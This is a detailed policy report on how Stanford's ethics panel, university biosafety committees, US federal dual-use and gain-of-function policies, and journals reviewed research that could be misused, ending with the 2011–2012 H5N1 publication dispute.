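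Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 seed grants, or 39 per cent of the total. Three of the seed grants went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

On 26 of the 35 seed grants, the panellists raised at least one ethical issue that the applicants had missed. Applicants mentioned possible malicious use in ten of their statements, and panellists raised it in their comments on eight proposals. Nobody knows how many of these concerns were justified or how many serious ones both groups missed.

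One seed-grant team planned models for interpreting satellite and similar images, and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. The team argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own, and promised to focus on sustainability. Panellists replied that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it. They suggested further work but did not require the team to respond.

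Another team was developing a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers or governments could use it to spy on people, and the panel asked for specific safeguards. Their reply covered data protection during the study but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then agreed to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper, and the panel recommended funding. An oppressive employer could still ignore those features, though a conscientious company might copy them.

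Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed grants, and people from 23 projects responded. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for that figure. The share was 67 per cent among those the panel had asked for a response.

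In interviews with 16 researchers, four named a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was considering making privacy the central question of its research on buildings. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected some influence. Five saw none, and one said the panel's advice about data collection arrived after the data had been collected.

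Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024) reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds, by November 2024. The reviews identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent of the institute's projects. In the first year the figure was at most 51 per cent of seed grants, assuming that applicants and panellists never raised the concern about the same project. AI had changed in the meantime, but part of the rise may also come from the instructions, to which the organisers had added examples of common risks. With so many projects flagged, the label alone does little to distinguish the few that could cause grave harm.

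In one later project, a team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. After reading the examples in the form, the team realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel pressed for stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel then began work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI does not report whether the team changed or withheld any part of the tool.

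The survey cannot show how much harm the panel prevented. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what researchers thought or planned before the process, so they could not tell how many would have made the same changes anyway. A few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the ethics review, and a third of the seed projects did not answer the survey. Researchers may also speak generously of a process that just helped them get funded, although people outside the panel conducted the interviews.

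The answers are about whether the review influenced a project's design, and a design can change without becoming safer. A team might rewrite its research question and still release a model that is just as easy to misuse. Similarly, 73 per cent of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, but a project can escape criticism because nobody has noticed the harm. In a stronger test, outside specialists would compare each original proposal with what the team released, without knowing which projects the panel had sent back.

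## Biosafety committees: containment and misuse

Stanford set up a new panel to review the harms that its human-subjects board leaves out. For pathogen research, many American universities instead gave this job to their biosafety committees, which have existed since the 1970s. Members of these committees know how to keep organisms inside a laboratory, but judging what a stranger might do with a published result takes different knowledge.

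### What the committee decides

The committees apply the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules, which NIH introduced nearly 50 years ago. Members start with the organism's risk group, which ranges from 1, for agents that do not make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents that cause serious or fatal disease and usually have no vaccine or treatment. They then consider how the planned genetic changes might alter the danger and how staff will handle the material, since needles and centrifuges create extra chances of exposure. Finally, they set a biosafety level from 1 to 4. At level 2, staff use safety cabinets for work that might create splashes or aerosols, and at level 4 they wear air-supplied suits or work through the gloves of a sealed cabinet.

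The committee also checks the researchers and the facility. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, the minutes must confirm that the researchers have had suitable safety training and must record the containment conditions.

For a few experiments, the Guidelines require approval from the NIH director as well as the committee. These experiments give a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally and that could make a disease harder to control. Even this extra review covers risks from the organism, not from information in a published paper. In 2018 NIH proposed amending the Guidelines' statement of purpose to make clear that their focus is biosafety.

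Seasonal influenza belongs to risk group 2. The virologist's committee would ask whether variants that escape antibodies need more than level 2 containment, whether her staff are vaccinated, and how they will dispose of waste. Even if she answered every question well and no virus ever left the building, readers could still learn from her paper which changes help the virus escape antibodies, and her model would still be on a public website. The committee might never look at the model, because software poses no infection risk to lab staff.

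A biosafety level applies only to the researcher's own laboratory, not to one that rebuilds a variant from her paper. Good containment can make a dangerous project easier to approve, because it removes the objection the committee is best placed to raise. When Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2018, critics worried mainly about what others could learn from the paper, and much less about a leak.

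### A second job for the same committee

In 2004 a National Academies panel proposed building on biosafety committees to review experiments that others might misuse. The federal dual-use policy of 2014 allowed a university to use an existing committee, such as its biosafety committee, as its dual-use review committee. Some universities still link the two committees closely. At the University of Georgia, the biosafety office and the biosafety committee manage the dual-use committee, according to the university's *Institutional Review Entity (IRE), Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)*.

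Combining containment and misuse review made practical sense because committee members already knew the organisms and laboratories and saw most of the relevant projects. But a biosafety officer expert in ventilation and waste may be no better than anyone else at foreseeing how someone might misuse the research. It is also unclear whether specialists would agree on a project's dual-use risk. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, noted how little empirical research there was on whether reviewers' judgements of this risk match.

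The US government's July 2026 policy treats biosafety and dual-use committees as separate but encourages universities to put biosafety committee members on the dual-use committee. That would keep those members' local knowledge, but it would not by itself bring in anyone who studies how people misuse science.

### Missing minutes and small teams

Early critics doubted that the committees were managing even their original job of containment. Edward Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons. He asked universities for their biosafety committees' minutes and used the responses to evaluate 218 committees. According to GMWatch's *breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), he concluded that institutions were ill prepared to review dual-use research and that widening the committees' mandate would be "unsound, and potentially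 dangerous". His complaints led NIH to investigate.

The committees and NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, which were broad enough to allow several readings. NIH sent two memoranda to clarify what it expected. Hammond then surveyed 444 registered committees, including some at companies and government laboratories, as announced in The Sunshine Project's *Sunshine Project 2006 IBC Survey* (2006). In a 2008 evaluation in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, he and Margaret Race reported serious shortcomings in how committees followed the Guidelines.

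These audits measured the quality of committees' records, which may not reflect how carefully members reviewed each project. Still, outsiders cannot check a committee that keeps no usable records, and a committee that struggles with paperwork may be a poor choice for a harder task. Checking is now easier because institutions must post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website. But NIH does not prescribe how detailed the minutes must be, so if they don't mention misuse, a researcher cannot tell whether members failed to discuss it or the discussion went unrecorded.

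*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024) reports a more recent survey of people who do the work. Researchers contacted 1,096 members of a professional association and people listed as contacts for biosafety committees. Between March and April 2024, 541 answered at least some of the questions. The researchers excluded 21 who worked outside the United States.

Security was a small part of the job for most respondents. Of the 295 who said how they divided their time, 205 spent about three quarters or more of it on biosafety, and only 17 spent that much on biosecurity, which covers theft and deliberate misuse. About 31 per cent (126 of 407) said their workplace did research covered by the 2014 dual-use policy, which would require the workplace to have a dual-use review committee. Another 50 did not know whether theirs did, which is worrying because their profession is to oversee such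 work.

Half of the academic respondents said that their institution also reviewed experiments for dual-use risk when the policy did not require it. Staffing seemed to matter, as 20 per cent of people who worked alone reported this, compared with 56 per cent of those in teams of five or more. People in large teams also rated their workplace's system for reporting violations, such as an anonymous hotline, more highly. Their average rating was 3.99 on a scale from 1 (not effective at all) to 5 (extremely effective), compared with 3.32 among people working alone. The average was 4.05 among government respondents, 3.72 among academics and 3.35 among commercial respondents.

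| Oversight programme | Financial support, rated by academics (1 = poor, 5 = excellent) | Effectiveness at reducing risk, rated by all respondents (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal controls on listed dangerous pathogens and toxins | 2.87 | not rated |
| 2014 dual-use policy | 2.13 | 2.80 |
| P3CO framework | 1.83 | 2.65 |

Academics surveyed thought the legally binding programme was better funded than the two policies on misuse and pandemic risk. A university short of staff will probably attend first to the rules that carry legal penalties. But the ratings are opinions, many respondents skipped questions, and several may have worked at the same institution. The link with team size is also hard to interpret, because universities that do more dangerous research hire more biosafety staff. Respondents who thought well of their own reporting system also tended to think well of federal policy, which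 may reflect only a generally positive outlook.

Sixty-four survey respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said that their workplaces did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The health department had received such research for review from only three institutions. Respondents may have used a looser definition than the department did, the work may have fallen outside the framework because it had no federal money, or the department may have missed most of it. The survey data don't show which explanation is correct, and each would call for a different remedy.

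Some of the confusion came from the rules. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists spent two days in Reno discussing a new federal dual-use policy due to take effect the following May. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analysed more than 200,000 words of transcripts in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. Participants supported the policy's aims but found its key terms undefined and its administrative burdens unfunded. One said that the people responsible for it "literally don't know how to apply this". Two universities could read the same text and send different projects for review. The organisers had invited participants through professional networks, so the transcripts show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are. The government withdrew the policy before anyone could see how it worked in practice.

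Participants at a follow-up meeting in Arizona in March 2026 discussed how such uncertainty affects behaviour. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, argue that when rules are vague and keep changing, staff put more effort into demonstrating compliance and less into managing risk. They also report that biosafety professionals sometimes soften or delay a warning for fear of seeming obstructive. If so, a committee can recognise a danger without recording a warning. They add that teams adjust and scale up experiments between formal reviews, so even a sound approval may no longer match the project.

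### Boston University's coronavirus study

In October 2022 a team at Boston University posted a preprint about a laboratory-made coronavirus that combined parts of two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The university's biosafety committee, which included scientists and local residents, had approved the research. The Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health department, had also approved it.

The preprint acknowledged funding from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH. Emily Erbelding, an official at the institute, told the news site STAT that the team had not made these experiments clear in its grant applications or progress reports. She said the institute would have wanted to discuss the plan beforehand and decide whether it needed review under the P3CO framework.

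The university replied that it had met all its obligations and had no duty to tell the institute. It had paid for the experiments itself, and the institute's money had only helped develop tools the team used. It also denied that the research had made the virus more dangerous. The university said that if there had been signs of this, the team would have stopped at once and reported them.

Both accounts can be true, because the two kinds of review apply under different conditions. The NIH Guidelines apply throughout an institution that receives NIH support for such research, so the biosafety committee had to review the project whoever paid for it. The P3CO framework applied to work that the health department was considering funding. If the university was right about the funding, it could properly send the project to the biosafety committee without sending it for P3CO review.

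Its second argument is weaker because review under the framework depended on what a team could reasonably expect to create, and a reassuring result does not establish what the team should have expected before the experiment. The university's promise to stop and report would also have taken effect only after a more dangerous virus existed.

The 2014 dual-use policy did not require a review either, because SARS-CoV-2 was not among its fifteen listed agents. Local approval therefore shows that the committee accepted the containment plan, but not that anyone had considered how a malicious reader might use the paper. The public dispute was mostly about whether the team should have made the virus at all.

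### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH published a proposed replacement for the Guidelines that would extend review to unmodified pathogens and toxins. According to CITI Program (2026), a compliance training provider, some work with new or poorly understood agents would need approval from both NIH and the committee. Institutions would have to notify NIH of the most serious incidents within 24 hours, and a new national centre would analyse data on accidents and near misses.

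The draft would also reduce the committees' work. Currently, the full committee must approve even low-risk projects that need its permission. Under the draft, NIH would let one member or a small group approve several kinds of low-risk research. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants or plant pathogens that do not cause human disease. That makes sense for a policy about human health, but committees would no longer have to review some research that someone could misuse to harm crops.

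None of this gives committees a duty to consider misuse. NIH's table of the most significant changes lists no such duty, and CITI Program's summary of the committees' responsibilities covers risk assessment, containment, monitoring, incidents and record-keeping. NIH (2026) would make a template for minutes compulsory, and the draft has headings for training, occupational health and biosafety level but none for misuse. Under risk assessment, committees would have to describe hazardous handling, such as using sharps or sorting cells, and the precautions against accidental exposure.

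A biosafety committee could still discuss misuse, because NIH would allow members to discuss matters outside the policy and decide for themselves whether to record them. The draft policy's stated purpose includes the "secure" conduct of research, and NIH invited comments on "addressing any biosecurity challenges". But for now, NIH proposes to widen the committees' containment role, while the separate July policy assigns dangerous pathogen research to dual-use committees and federal reviewers.

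NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page still described the text as a draft in September. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH does not appear to have published a final version by November. The policy will take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

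## Dual-use review of pathogen research before funding

Biosafety committees mainly assess whether a pathogen could escape from the laboratory. Since 2012 the US government has also wanted reviewers to consider whether the results could help someone cause harm deliberately, preferably before it funds the work. Nobody can study every grant proposal that closely, so officials needed a rule for choosing which ones to examine. They have rewritten the rule several times, and each version has covered a different set of projects.

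### A list of fifteen agents

The 2012 policy, which followed a dispute over two bird-flu papers, told federal agencies to search their own portfolios for dual-use research of concern. The 2014 policy gave universities a matching duty. Both applied only if a project involved one of 15 agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or highly pathogenic avian influenza. The researchers also had to expect one of seven outcomes:

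- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

A project that met both conditions then went to the university's dual-use review committee. If the committee judged it to be dual-use research of concern, the university wrote a plan to reduce the risk, which the funding agency had to approve. The plan covered how the team would do the work and how it would communicate its results.

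A list is easy to apply because a researcher knows whether her freezer contains anthrax, and an inspector can check. All 15 agents were also on a longer list kept by the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. But officials can only list dangers they already know about, and a new coronavirus was on neither list when it began killing people in 2020.

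According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the programme, left SARS-CoV-2 off the list because they feared that listing it would slow the response to the pandemic. Laboratories would have had to report every patient sample in which they found the virus, and only registered laboratories could have done the research needed for new treatments. The law allows the CDC to waive such duties in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days.

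In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned work that could make SARS-CoV-2 more dangerous. The agency responded in November by adding certain laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its list of regulated agents. The rule did not cover the virus that Boston University announced in 2022, because both of that virus's parent strains were SARS-CoV-2.

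### "Reasonably anticipated"

Under the P3CO framework of 2017, which did not depend on a list, NIH and the health department's other funding agencies had to refer any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and seriously sicken or kill many of them. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous, along with surveillance and vaccine production.

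A departmental group reviewed only the proposals that funding agencies referred to it, and judged each against eight criteria. Its members asked whether the science was sound, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the institution could cope with accidents and security breaches. They also asked whether the team would communicate its results responsibly, so they could consider how the published work might be misused.

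Nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". An expert told GAO that one reader might take it to mean "more likely than not" and another "certain". Neither reader would refer for review an experiment with a 10 per cent chance of producing a virus that could start a pandemic, though few people would ignore a risk of that size.

Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed that the phrase was subjective. NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough. Yet the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, had written its own guidance, in which it told staff to refer proposals when in doubt.

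NIAID also decided which proposals to refer for departmental review. A programme officer screened each outside proposal, and a committee within the institute made the final decision. An institute that wants a line of research to succeed has some reason to read a vague phrase narrowly, and outsiders could not see how NIAID was reading it. White House guidance had recommended leaving referral decisions to an office that did not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. GAO criticised the undefined standard and the secrecy of the departmental review, but did not fault NIAID's independence.

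Officials also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret, so the auditors could not judge whether the group had the expertise it needed. The officials said they were protecting staff, some of whom had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research.

### The EcoHealth grant

One disputed project never reached the departmental group. NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. Its partners included the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH officials told GAO that the newly discovered bat viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen because they had not been shown to infect humans. The officials also did not expect the planned experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people.

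Scientists already had some reason for concern, because a 2013 study had found that a coronavirus from a horseshoe bat could infect human cells in the laboratory (GAO, *High Risk Research*, 2026). Such a finding is much weaker evidence than a sick patient, but it is often the only kind available before an outbreak. If officials wait for proof that a virus infects people before reviewing research on it, they will miss some viruses when review could do the most good.

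According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, one member of an NIH review committee wrote of such work that if the change involved "just one gene", it "should be OK". The group obtained the emails. The member may have been right, but applicants and the public had no way of knowing that the committee was using this rule of thumb.

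NIH eventually spotted a risk after EcoHealth's second annual progress report described SARS-like hybrid viruses. It added a condition to the next year's award requiring EcoHealth to stop the work if any of the altered viruses grew faster than a set limit.

The health department's inspector general found in a January 2023 audit that NIH did not follow up on a missing progress report until nearly two years after it was due. That report described virus growth that had reached the limit. The inspector general also found that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply with the condition. EcoHealth said that it had tried to file the report on time but that NIH's computer system had locked it out.

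NIH had recognised a danger and set a limit, but it relied on the grantee to report a breach and was slow to notice when no report came. Departmental review might not have prevented this, because funding agencies were also responsible for monitoring the projects that the group had reviewed.

### Four referrals

By September 2022 the health department had reviewed three proposals under the framework, all from NIAID and all on influenza. A fourth followed in 2024, according to *Research Reviews*, a web page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, which coordinated the reviews.

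Two of the four were avian influenza projects that NIH had first funded in 2013. In October 2014 the government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and the researchers had to spend the money on other work. NIH sent both projects to the departmental group in 2018. The group found no safer way to answer the same questions and recommended funding the projects with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. NIAID released the money in 2019 and wrote the recommendations into the awards, including extra reporting duties. Both projects have since ended.

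NIH had already identified those two under the pause. From 2017 to 2024, then, the "reasonably anticipated" test led to only two new referrals.

One of these, in 2019, came from a network of influenza research centres. Official accounts of the review differ. ASPR reports that the group found the part involving enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed, and that NIAID recommended removing it and funded the rest. According to GAO, the group found the proposal acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after a revision that avoided such pathogens. In both accounts NIH did not fund the most dangerous part, but they disagree on whether the reviewers would have allowed it.

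The group also found the enhanced-pathogen work in the 2024 proposal unacceptable, and NIAID funded none of the project. Because the proposal is not public, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers objected to or whether they were right.

These reviews had more visible effects than most described so far. Two projects went ahead under new conditions, one lost its riskiest part, and one received no funding. All four had already passed scientific peer review, so the group was not merely rejecting weak science. Its recommendations were not binding, but NIAID appears to have acted on them.

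A refusal blocked only the health department's funding. The department had no oversight of privately funded work on enhanced pathogens unless the pathogen was a select agent. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of this research private funders supported.

### Counts that the public cannot see

NIH has a public count of the projects it supports involving the 15 agents and toxins listed in dual-use policy, but it does not regularly publish how many of them it identifies as dual-use research of concern. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving these agents and toxins between December 2017 and June 2024. Many projects ran for several years, so adding the annual figures would count them more than once.

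Twice a year, agencies tell the White House how many of their projects used a listed agent, how many might produce one of the seven outcomes, and how many were dual-use research of concern. For the last group, they also describe the risks and safeguards. Publishing the three totals would show how many projects are ruled out at each step. If 250 projects used a listed agent and researchers said only two might produce one of the outcomes, for instance, an outsider could ask whether the researchers were judging this too casually.

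In January 2026 GAO recommended that the health department publish the results of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects. Officials at ASPR and the CDC supported releasing general information, including the number of projects turned down because of risk. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials said that they did not publish such information because nobody required them to, and that the FDA had never refused to fund or approve a pathogen project because of its risks.

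The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. By December 2025 it had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and to say more about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria.

GAO concluded that the agencies' procedures were generally consistent with federal biosafety guidance. But its auditors did not check whether staff followed those procedures, so the finding provides little evidence that the agencies caught the right projects.

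The four P3CO referrals are just as hard to interpret. Scientists may rarely propose such dangerous work, or NIAID may have missed some of it or read the definition too narrowly. Respondents to the biosafety survey reported possible cases at dozens of institutions, but the survey can't show which explanation is correct.

Referral counts may also omit some risky work. When NIAID's committee decided that a proposal needed departmental review, the applicants could remove or change the part that triggered it. If they did, the committee's review had worked, but no referral appeared in the record.

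A random audit of the proposals that NIAID did not refer would help. But if outside specialists read 100 of them and found none that should have gone to the group, the true share could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which would be seven or eight out of 250 projects.

Some other review systems publish more about their decisions. The Federal Select Agent Program reports each year how many especially risky experiments it reviewed, approved and denied. Stanford's ethics panel reported how many proposals it reviewed and how many it sent back, so readers can at least calculate the share it sent back.

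Germany has a broader system. In 2014 the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, called on research institutions to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research. These committees can consider research in any discipline and do not use a fixed list of agents. A national joint committee surveys them and reports on their cases. But the committees only advise, and they rely largely on researchers to bring them projects. A small number of cases could therefore mean either that dangerous projects are rare or that researchers do not recognise them.

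### The suspensions of 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that would merge the dual-use rules and the P3CO framework. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and would place substantial new burdens on researchers and universities. Supporters of broader review could reply that the old list of agents omitted a virus that caused a pandemic.

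The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for a halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy was ready.

NIH followed on 18 June with its *Implementation Update* (2025), which suspended such research in the United States and ended funding for it in countries of concern and those with inadequate oversight. Scientists had to report any of their projects that met the new definition, unless NIH had already identified them. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, they had until 30 June, and the duty extended to unfunded collaborations and related research.

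NIH suspended roughly 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The tuberculosis bacterium was not among the 15 agents on the old list. It already infects people worldwide and kills more than a million a year. Treating the disease requires understanding how the bacterium resists drugs, but resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes that can make research "dangerous".

The number of projects that officials identified changed greatly with the definition.

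| Period | What officials were looking for | Projects identified |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful | 21 |
| P3CO framework, 2017 to 2024 | Work reasonably anticipated to involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | 4, including two from the pause |
| Executive order, 2025 | Work on any agent that could produce one of seven dangerous outcomes and serious harm to society | roughly 40 |

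Many of the newly suspended projects may never have met the P3CO framework's definition, and some may have posed little danger, so the jump from four to 40 does not show that the framework had missed 36 dangerous projects. The tuberculosis research does not prove that the suspensions were a mistake either, since a new drug-resistant strain could do great harm. Independent specialists would have to judge each project to determine which ones were dangerous. The suspensions also took research time from every harmless project on the list.

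### The 2026 ban

The executive order had set a 120-day deadline for a new policy, which fell in early September 2025. On 18 September, Britschgi (2025) reported in the magazine *Reason* that people who wanted tighter limits feared the administration was backing away from its promise. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026.

The policy keeps essentially the same seven outcomes but drops the list of agents. It also makes the required level of risk clearer. A project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if scientists in the field would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The experiment with a 10 per cent chance of producing a pandemic virus would probably now need review. But the policy does not define "non-trivial" with a number, and specialists can still disagree about whether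 the harm to society would be serious enough.

No agency may fund a project that falls under the ban, whatever precautions the team offers. The risk plan is meant to change the experiment so that dangerous gain-of-function work does not happen. Under the P3CO framework, by contrast, reviewers could recommend funding work with enhanced pathogens if they thought the benefits justified the risks.

The new third-party body also differs from the old departmental group in who runs it and what it must make public. ASPR says that a federally funded research and development centre, an outside organisation that does research for the government, will administer the body to protect its independence. The body must disclose its members' names and publish an annual report on its recommendations. The report does not have to include the number of proposals that researchers declared safe, or what the body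 found when it audited those declarations. Without this information, outsiders still will not be able to estimate how many dangerous projects the system misses.

The process starts with the researcher's own declaration, so its reliability depends heavily on her incentives. If she says her project might be dangerous, she faces months of review and may have to redesign or abandon it. If she wrongly says it is safe and someone finds out, she can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and her university can also be penalised. Every award must make compliance a condition that matters to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. These penalties will discourage dishonest answers only if researchers think someone is likely to check.

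These rules may also deter honest researchers from useful work. A scientist can lose funding even for failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. Once she realises that her work may fall under the ban, she has 24 hours to notify her university and the funding agency. A researcher who is unsure whether the ban covers her tuberculosis project might reasonably choose a safer topic.

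The policy covers some privately funded work. Universities that receive federal life-science money must report such projects to their main funding agency each year. Companies and institutes that receive none are only encouraged to adopt similar procedures. The US government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new laws. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

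Supporters value the policy's clear prohibition. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit government-wide ban on research that could endanger American lives. The US government argues that one standard will replace several "complex and subjective policies" and help restore public trust. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

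The two sides disagree partly about how useful the research has been. GAO interviewed eight specialists, chosen to include both those who emphasised the risks and those who emphasised the benefits. Seven said this kind of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had helped scientists test quickly whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. A sceptic said that drug and vaccine developers respond to threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never appear there.

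They also disagreed about whether such research had already caused a catastrophe. Seven of the eight identified no outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, while the eighth thought the evidence showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. If the majority is right, the case for a ban rests on harms that have not yet happened. That case could still be a good one, since a single pandemic could outweigh decades of useful findings, but the benefits of a ban would be very hard to measure.

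### Waiting for the new system

The first deadlines have passed with little visible progress. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the third-party body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. ASPR has posted no reviews for 2026 and promises more details about the body "at a later date". Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still lists the policy among future changes to watch. NIH does not appear to have issued its own requirements since then.

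Whether the agencies are late depends on which part of the policy one reads. One passage allows 120 days for guidance to research institutions, and another gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue implementation guidance. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) explained to members of American biology societies that the suspension ordered in 2025 remains in force in the meantime. Some scientists have waited about 17 months to learn whether they can resume their work.

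## Review at the point of publication

By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the research is done and colleagues may already have heard the results. The editor can reject the paper, delay it, ask the authors to cut details or describe their safety precautions, or publish an editorial alongside it. If the paper is rejected, the authors can submit it to another journal or post it online.

The US government has few options at this stage either. Under a 1985 presidential directive, it can only classify basic research or let scientists publish it, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. The National Academies point out that the First Amendment also limits the government's power to suppress results, especially those it did not pay for. So it relies on advice, chiefly from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that considers how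 others might misuse legitimate biological research.

Journals have not always taken the advice. In 2005 the board reviewed two papers on the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. It recommended publishing both, with added passages on the benefits to public health. *Science* printed its paper with an editorial but without the added passages. Its editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials could advise journals but could not order them to withhold a paper merely because they thought it sensitive.

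### The bird-flu papers

Six years later the board faced a harder case. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*. The other team, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, submitted to *Nature*.

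Both projects had already passed review. NIH had funded them after scientific peer review. The university's biosafety committee had approved the Wisconsin laboratory's containment, and the Dutch laboratory had approval for its containment under the Netherlands' rules on genetically modified organisms. But no federal rule had required those reviewers to consider how a hostile reader could use the results. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the dual-use policy of 2012, which followed the dispute, would have caught both projects when the researchers first proposed them.

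The alarm began in September 2011 when, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta. Flu scientists there therefore knew the main finding before the board had read either manuscript. Accounts differ on who then called the board in. Epstein says US officials did, while *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors did. If the editors did, journal screening at least got the manuscripts referred to the board.

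In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the mutations and experimental details that would let someone repeat the work. Approved researchers would receive the full versions. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board's reasoning that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". Members worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in laboratories that copied the experiments.

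In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such research for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, but it did not settle what to do with the papers. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together flu and public health experts, who favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. Critics said the organisers had made that outcome likely by inviting so many flu virologists.

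The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's with further changes to the text. The authors had clarified their results, and the majority now thought that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the details could help people watch for dangerous strains in birds. Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the paper abroad as an export. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

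The board had the remit to consider misuse, received the papers, and recognised a danger. Its review delayed publication by months and made the papers clearer, but the experimental details it had wanted to withhold were published anyway. The board may have overestimated the risk in its first vote and corrected this in its second. Or some members may still have seen the danger but concluded that nobody could keep the details from the wrong people. The vote counts are consistent with both explanations, and six members remained unpersuaded about Fouchier's paper.

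### Redaction or full publication

The simplest argument for redaction is that it delays release, which could give health agencies time to prepare treatments or improve surveillance. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, two microbiologists who advised the National Academies, suggested "slowing down access to dangerous information temporarily" instead of releasing it immediately.

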